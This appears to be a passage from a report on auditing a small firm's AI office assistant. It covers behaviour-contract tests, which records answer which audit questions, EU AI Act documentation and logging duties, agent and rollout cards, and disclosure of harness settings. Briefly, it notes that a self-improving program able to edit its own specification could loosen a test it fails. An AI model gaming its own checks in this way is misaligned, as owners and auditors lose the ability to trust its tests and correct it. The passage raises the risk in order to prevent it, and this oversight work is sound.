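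The paper demonstrates the idea with a small program that contains no language model. The program must supply 600 kilowatts from two sites. One has 400 kilowatts to spare, and the record for the other is missing. An ordinary version treats the missing record as zero and reports a shortage of 200 kilowatts. This version runs as coded, and its answer is a fault only because the contract forbids treating a missing record as zero. A second version follows the contract by reporting that it has insufficient evidence and naming the missing site. When the record exists and is zero, both versions correctly report the shortage.

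A contract also helps assign responsibility for a mistake. If it has a clear rule and a test for the situation, and the assistant still got it wrong, the fault lies in the assistant or its sources of information. If the rule exists but nobody wrote a test for it, the testing was incomplete. If the rule is missing or ambiguous, the owner has to decide what she wanted. For the disputed reply, a missing or ambiguous rule would point to the owner's requirements rather than the software.

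The evidence for the method is thin so far. The paper's other example, an agent that approves product reviews, uses invented numbers. The paper calls a controlled study with a real model the most important next step. It also acknowledges that a contract covers only the failures someone thought to include.

One could reply that a specification file can carry the tests itself, which would make a second document unnecessary. The paper's own test scenarios are short YAML or JSON records, and Gertler and colleagues' format has a required entry for the checks on an agent's work. The accounting firm could add something like this to its file:

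```yaml
tests:
  - id: FEES-1
    situation: A client asks for a price, and the only similar invoice is another client's.
    expected: Send the question to the owner. Do not quote the invoice.
    trials: 5
```

This would give an auditor a standard for judging the reply, if the test was in the file on 17 September. The reply is right that the tests don't need their own document, but who can change them matters more. If a learning program can edit the whole file, it could loosen a test that its new instructions fail. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* forbids a program that improves an agent from changing the criteria for judging it. The owner could enforce that rule within one file if her software can protect a single section, but a separate file that only she can edit is probably simpler.

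The number of tests also affects how likely the check is to catch a rare failure. The paper requires an agent to pass every trial of every safety test, with three to five trials each. An assistant that reveals a fee in 5% of trials would pass one five-trial test about 77% of the time (0.95^5), but would pass all of twenty such tests less than 1% of the time (0.95^100). These figures assume that the trials are independent and that every situation is equally risky.

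### Which record answers which question

Few small firms will have all of these records. The last column lists what remains uncertain even when the auditor has the right record.

| Audit question | Record that answers it | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| What had the owner set the assistant up to do? | The file and prompts in force that day, with digests | Whether the settings took effect |
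| Which settings were in force? | The run-start record, later changes and the request as sent | Settings inside a rented service |
| Which model wrote the reply? | The model name that the engine or provider reported, and the provider's bill | Changes behind that name |
| What did the model read first? | The trace, with tool results and retrieved notes | Which of it influenced the reply |
| Could the assistant search invoices without approval? | The permission rule in force, and a test of it | Other routes to the same information |
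| Did the owner approve the reply? | The approval record, with the text she saw | Whether she read it carefully |
| What did the assistant send? | The mail company's log and the client's copy | Why it sent that |
| Who changed the set-up? | The change history, stored outside the assistant's reach | Changes that nobody recorded |
| Is the trace complete? | Entry numbers, declared gaps and outside records | Actions that left no outside record |
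| Was the reply wrong? | The behaviour contract or tests in force that day | Situations that nobody foresaw |
| What caused the mistake? | Repeated runs of the recorded request, with one thing changed each time | Causes that nobody tested |

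## Using the file as documentation for regulators and buyers

The accounting firm's owner gathered her records after a complaint about one reply, but regulators and large customers often want documents before anything has gone wrong, and they decide what those documents must cover. A specification file can document much of the technical set-up, but it usually leaves out what the assistant is for, how well it works and who supervises it. Legal documentation requirements cover those too.

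### Whom the EU AI Act binds

The European Union's AI Act requires detailed documentation only for AI systems that it classes as high-risk. Annex III lists high-risk uses, and National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement as examples. Annex I covers AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate.

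The provider must write the documentation. The provider is whoever develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under their own name. A deployer is an organisation that uses a system in its work. One firm can be both, because using a system it built for itself also counts as putting it into service.

An assistant that files mail for accountants is probably not high-risk. But if job applications arrive in the same mailbox and the owner adds one sentence telling the assistant to rank the applicants, that is an employment use, and it could make her the provider of a high-risk system.

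The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for the products in Annex I. A system already in service before the relevant date is exempt unless its design changes significantly afterwards. High-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change.

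For an assistant that edits its own set-up, the exemption depends on good records. If the owner started ranking applicants with it in 2026, she would need the version in force on 1 December 2027 to show that the assistant's design had not changed significantly since then.

The amending regulation includes "Agentic AI" in a list of codes for the kinds of system that certification bodies may assess, but it does not specify which harness settings providers should document. Gertler and colleagues found no law, in the EU or elsewhere, that prescribes a common record of the harness. Colorado's SB 26-189 requires developers to document automated decision-making technology that materially influences consequential decisions. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, and South Korea's AI Basic Act contain transparency or reporting duties for the companies and systems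 they cover. An ordinary office assistant could fall outside all three laws.

### What the firm's records would supply

Article 11 of the EU Act requires the provider to write the technical documentation before the system goes into service and to keep it up to date. The European Commission's *Article 11*, which includes the 2026 amendments, allows smaller companies to use a simplified form that the Commission has to produce. The accounting firm could use this form but would still have to address the elements listed in Annex IV.

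The table below compares the firm's records with the main elements of the European Commission's *Annex IV* and the logging duty in Article 12. It assumes that the assistant ranks applicants and that the owner has kept every record recommended so far.

| Requirement | Supplied by | Still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Intended purpose and version (point 1a) | Another record: change history, for the version | A statement of purpose |
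| Links to other software and hardware (1b) | Spec, in part | Systems behind the remote tools |
| Software versions (1c) | Another record: lock file | Versions inside rented services |
| Intended hardware (1e) | Another record: run-start record, for the computer in use | Other hardware that would be suitable |
| Instructions for use (1h) | Absent | The whole document |
| Design logic and the reasons for it (2b) | Spec, for the logic | Reasons, assumptions and trade-offs |
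| Training data (2d) | Absent | Information from the model's developer |
| Human oversight (2e and 3) | Spec, for the approval rules | An assessment of whether they are adequate |
| Pre-determined changes (2f) | Spec, for the learning policy | Effects on performance, and how the system will stay compliant |
| Tests (2g) | Another record: saved results | Signed reports, and tests for discrimination |
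| Cybersecurity (2h) | Spec, for sandbox and permission settings | Protection of the computer and accounts |
| Accuracy for particular groups, and foreseeable risks (3) | Absent | The whole analysis |
| Risk management (5) | Absent | The whole description |
| Changes over the system's life (6) | Another record: change history | Changes that nobody recorded |
| Monitoring plan (9) | Absent | The whole plan |
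| Automatic logging (Article 12) | Another record: trace and change history | Events that the software doesn't log |

The specification file does not fully meet the requirement in any row. It is most useful for questions about how the assistant was built and least useful for questions about how it affects people, such as whether it ranks older applicants unfairly.

The missing statement of purpose matters most, because the purpose largely decides whether the Act's high-risk duties apply. The instruction "rank the job applicants" would alert a reader to a possible high-risk use, but "put the most promising messages first" could have the same effect in a mailbox full of applications. The owner can fix this by stating the assistant's intended and prohibited uses in a sentence or two, either in the file or in an accompanying document.

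An assistant's learning policy could be most useful in the entry on pre-determined changes. The Act treats a change as a "substantial modification" if the provider did not plan for it in the original assessment and it affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. A provider therefore has good reason to describe planned changes in advance. But a policy that lets a larger model edit any instruction, as long as test scores improve, hardly describes those changes. A list of what may and may not change, with the tests for each kind of change, would describe them better.

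The owner cannot write the entry on training data by herself, because the model's developer has the information. The amended Article 25, printed in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), requires the provider of a high-risk system to agree in writing with its suppliers on the information and technical access it needs. Suppliers of free, open-source tools are exempt, which should cover Ollama. The exemption doesn't apply to general-purpose models, even those with an open-source licence. A small firm would probably have to accept the model developer's standard terms.

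### What the Act requires of logs

Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be designed so that they can record events automatically throughout their lifetime. According to Future of Life Institute's *Article 12*, the log has to help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system in use. The article sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a crowd. These include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result.

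For other systems, appliedAI Institute's *Record-keeping* notes that the Act does not specify which data to record. A log of every message and tool call can help identify a substantial modification only if it also covers changes to the set-up, so the owner should include her change history and run-start records.

A system could also have a logging feature that nobody has turned on, as with OpenJarvis' default settings. Such a system is arguably "technically able" to keep logs, but its provider would have none to show an inspector. A line in the specification file that turns logging on would be useful evidence that the provider intended to keep logs, though only the logs themselves show that it worked.

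The retention periods for logs and technical documentation differ greatly. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*, a law firm's copy of the article, gives a minimum of six months for logs under the provider's control, unless other law provides otherwise. Another firm, Hogan Lovells, gives ten years for technical documentation, counted from when the system goes on the market or into service. If these rules applied to the office assistant, the owner might delete the log of 17 September 2026 the following March but keep the description of the system until 2036. A client who complained after a year could then learn how the assistant was supposed to work, but the log of what it did would be gone.

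### Cards written for people

Few buyers want to read a configuration file, and researchers have proposed several shorter documents, usually called cards. The model card, introduced in 2019, describes a trained model, including its intended uses, test results and limitations. It is useful to someone choosing a model, but it does not cover a particular assistant's tools and permissions.

*Agent Cards* (Urteaga-Reyesvera and Lopez Murphy, 2025) extends the idea to whole agents. Its template covers an agent's role, memory, tools, monitoring, governance, known limitations and test results, along with a digest of the agent's prompt. In the paper's example card, a tax assistant called TaxBot may draft emails to clients and open case tickets by itself, but it needs approval before it files a tax return or changes a client's profile. The card also lists a hallucination rate (how often the assistant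 invents facts) of under 1%.

The card is a YAML file and looks like a specification file, but the software's instructions describe only reading a card and registering the agent with a monitoring program. Some other program has to enforce the approval rule, and a reader can't tell from the card whether one does. The hallucination rate on the card is a target, which a hurried buyer could mistake for a test result.

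Another format called *Agent Cards*, published on Hugging Face, puts a machine-readable header above sections written for people. Cards in this format should report cost and failure data as well as scores, because two agents with the same score can differ greatly in both. VIPS's *A2A Agent Card* describes a third kind of agent card, a file used in Google's A2A protocol that gives other programs an agent's capabilities and connection details. A buyer who asks for "the agent card" should say which kind she means.

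*Harness Engineering for Language Agents* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) presents HarnessCard, a format for research papers in which researchers report the model, instructions, tools, memory policy, retries, budgets, human interventions and permissions behind a result. The paper also reviews 63 documents on harness engineering. Only 5 of the 38 papers and benchmarks gave prominence to governance, which includes permissions, compared with 9 of the 25 engineering notes and similar documents. He, Zhou and colleagues chose the documents themselves, so the counts don't represent the whole field, but they suggest that someone who reads only the research papers about an agent may learn little about what it is allowed to do.

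The rollout card, by Masters and colleagues, preserves the runs behind a score and the rule used to calculate it. Its most original part is the "drops manifest", a list of what each analysis ignored or excluded. The list matters because a score can leave out behaviour a buyer cares about. Masters and colleagues re-examined public records from GAP, a project on tool safety, and found forbidden tool calls in 20.6% of the responses that had been certified as safe.

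| Format | What it describes | Main gap for an auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Model card | A trained model | The harness |
| Agent card | One version of an agent | The settings in force in a particular run |
| HarnessCard | The set-up behind a published result | Changes after publication |
| Rollout card | The runs behind a score, and the scoring | Use by customers |

None of these replaces a specification file, because software can't build an agent from them. But they have room for the purpose, limitations and test results that such files usually lack, so a buyer is better off with both.

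### Letting a program write the document

TaxBot's card gives 10 October 2025 as the date of its last update. If a developer added a tool the next day, the card would be wrong until someone edited it. A program can avoid this by building the card from the configuration each time the developer releases a new version. It copies the model's name, the list of tools and the approval rules, so a new tool automatically appears in the next card.

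The program that builds the card should use the settings in force at the start of a run, because a card built from the specification file alone could describe an approval rule that another program had turned off. The card describes the settings only at that moment, so it also needs a link to the record of later changes.

A program can't copy the purpose or the known limitations from a file that doesn't contain them, so someone has to write those parts by hand, and they still go stale. A simple precaution is to store, with each handwritten paragraph, a digest of the settings it describes. Suppose the owner wrote "The assistant can't see invoices" in September, and a learning program added the invoice tool a week later. The digest of the tool list would no longer match, and the program could hold back the new card until the owner had checked the sentence. She might still approve it without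 thinking, but she would have been reminded to check.

### The dispute over disclosure

Companies have understandable reasons to keep these documents private. Gertler and colleagues acknowledge that a description of a harness can reveal design choices a vendor considers proprietary. The risk is greater with a specification file because it is short and ready to run. A competitor who obtained one could load it the same afternoon, whereas understanding the equivalent program code might take weeks. There is also a security risk, because an attacker could use the list of actions that need no approval to choose which ones to target.

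Critics answer that buyers and auditors can't check what they can't see. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) accepts that the EU Act protects legitimate trade secrets, but warns that companies can obstruct the Act's transparency duties by claiming that a system's basic functions are proprietary. The fact that an assistant asks before it sends mail, for example, hardly seems like a trade secret.

A company could publish the file's lists of tools and permissions and keep the prompt private. The prompt may contain months of work, while the lists are usually less original and more important to a buyer. Publishing only the lists would not fully satisfy the accounting firm's clients, because the prompt contains the rule they care about most, that the assistant must never mention one client's fee to another.

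He and colleagues suggest that companies describe a secret harness in more general terms and state what they have withheld. Rollout cards take a similar approach to private traces, listing which fields are missing, why, and whether the reader has a full trace, a redacted one or only a summary. This is a modest requirement, but it at least prevents readers from mistaking a partial record for a complete one.

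European law also gives different readers different amounts of information. *Authority-Mediated Trade Secrecy in the AI Act* (Margoni and King, 2026) describes how the most sensitive information goes to narrower audiences under confidentiality. *Article 78*, reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, requires authorities to protect any trade secrets they receive, including source code. Under Article 74, as published by Mishcon de Reya, authorities can demand the source code of a high-risk system only if they need it to assess compliance and have exhausted the documentation and tests or found them insufficient.

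This last rule may make specification files unexpectedly important. An inspector can read a company's approval rules at the start if they are in a specification file that forms part of the technical documentation, but she may have to try everything else first if they exist only in program code. Companies might argue that a specification file is itself source code, since software runs from it, and the quoted text does not settle the point.

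### Publishing a digest and keeping the file private

Gertler and colleagues do not ask companies to publish their source code or private prompts. A company could instead publish the digest of each file and show the file itself only to authorised reviewers. In a dispute, the reviewer can check the file she receives against the public digest.

The arrangement fails if the company loses the file, because the settings can't be recovered from the digest alone. A company with something to hide might even want to lose it. A contract or regulation that calls for digests should also require the company to keep the files for a stated period, preferably with someone else holding a copy.

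Other weaknesses are easier to fix. If a company has changed only ten on/off settings in a public template, an outsider could compute the digests of all 1,024 combinations and find the one that matches. Adding a long random value to the file before computing the digest prevents this. A company could also publish digests for several versions and later produce whichever version looks best, so each digest needs a version number and the dates that version was in use. If the company computes a separate digest for each part of the file, each with its own random value, it can show a buyer the permissions without revealing the prompt.

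A match still doesn't show that the assistant ran with those settings, so the reviewer also needs a run-start record with the same digest.

### Who could require the records

Regulators have the strongest powers, but only over some companies. The 2026 amendments allow the AI Office, the Commission's supervisory body for AI, to order companies under its direct supervision to explain their systems and to retain any documents it considers necessary. It can fine companies that supply incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. But an order to retain documents cannot recover a file that someone has already overwritten.

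Gertler and colleagues think that institutional buyers and leaderboards are more likely than a new law to bring about harness records. A hospital or a government department has enough bargaining power to make the records a condition of purchase. The accounting firm probably does not, though it may benefit if vendors produce the same documents for everyone.

Gertler and colleagues cite the software bill of materials as a precedent. Executive Order 14028, which President Biden signed in May 2021, used the US government's purchasing power to encourage software suppliers to list the components of their products. Gertler and colleagues don't measure how complete the lists were, so the precedent supports the idea that a partial list can be useful but not that suppliers will produce good ones. The comparison is also limited because a program's components are largely settled when the supplier ships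 it, and software can detect many of them automatically, whereas an agent's instructions, memories and permissions may change the next day.

Operators of benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing agents, could act sooner because they can refuse to list a result that lacks the required records. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) proposes a disclosure list for them that includes time limits, network access, tool-selection rules, retries and the treatment of long conversations. It argues that omitting any item makes it hard to tell the model's contribution from the harness's.

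Vendors also need to disclose how they score results. Masters and colleagues examined 50 widely used code repositories for training and testing AI, and found that none reported the number of failed or skipped runs beside the main score. They also re-scored saved results without rerunning any agents. On MLE-Bench, a test of machine-learning engineering, the pass rate was 34.2% under one definition of success and 13.3% under another. On τ-bench, changing the grader reversed the ranking of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A buyer who compared two vendors' scores without knowing the scoring rules could easily choose the wrong vendor.

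Even a fully documented benchmark score may come from a different configuration than the one on sale. A vendor may run the benchmark with a larger budget, more retries or fewer approval rules than its customers get. The buyer should ask for the digest of the tested configuration and compare it with the product's. If they differ, she should ask to see which settings changed.
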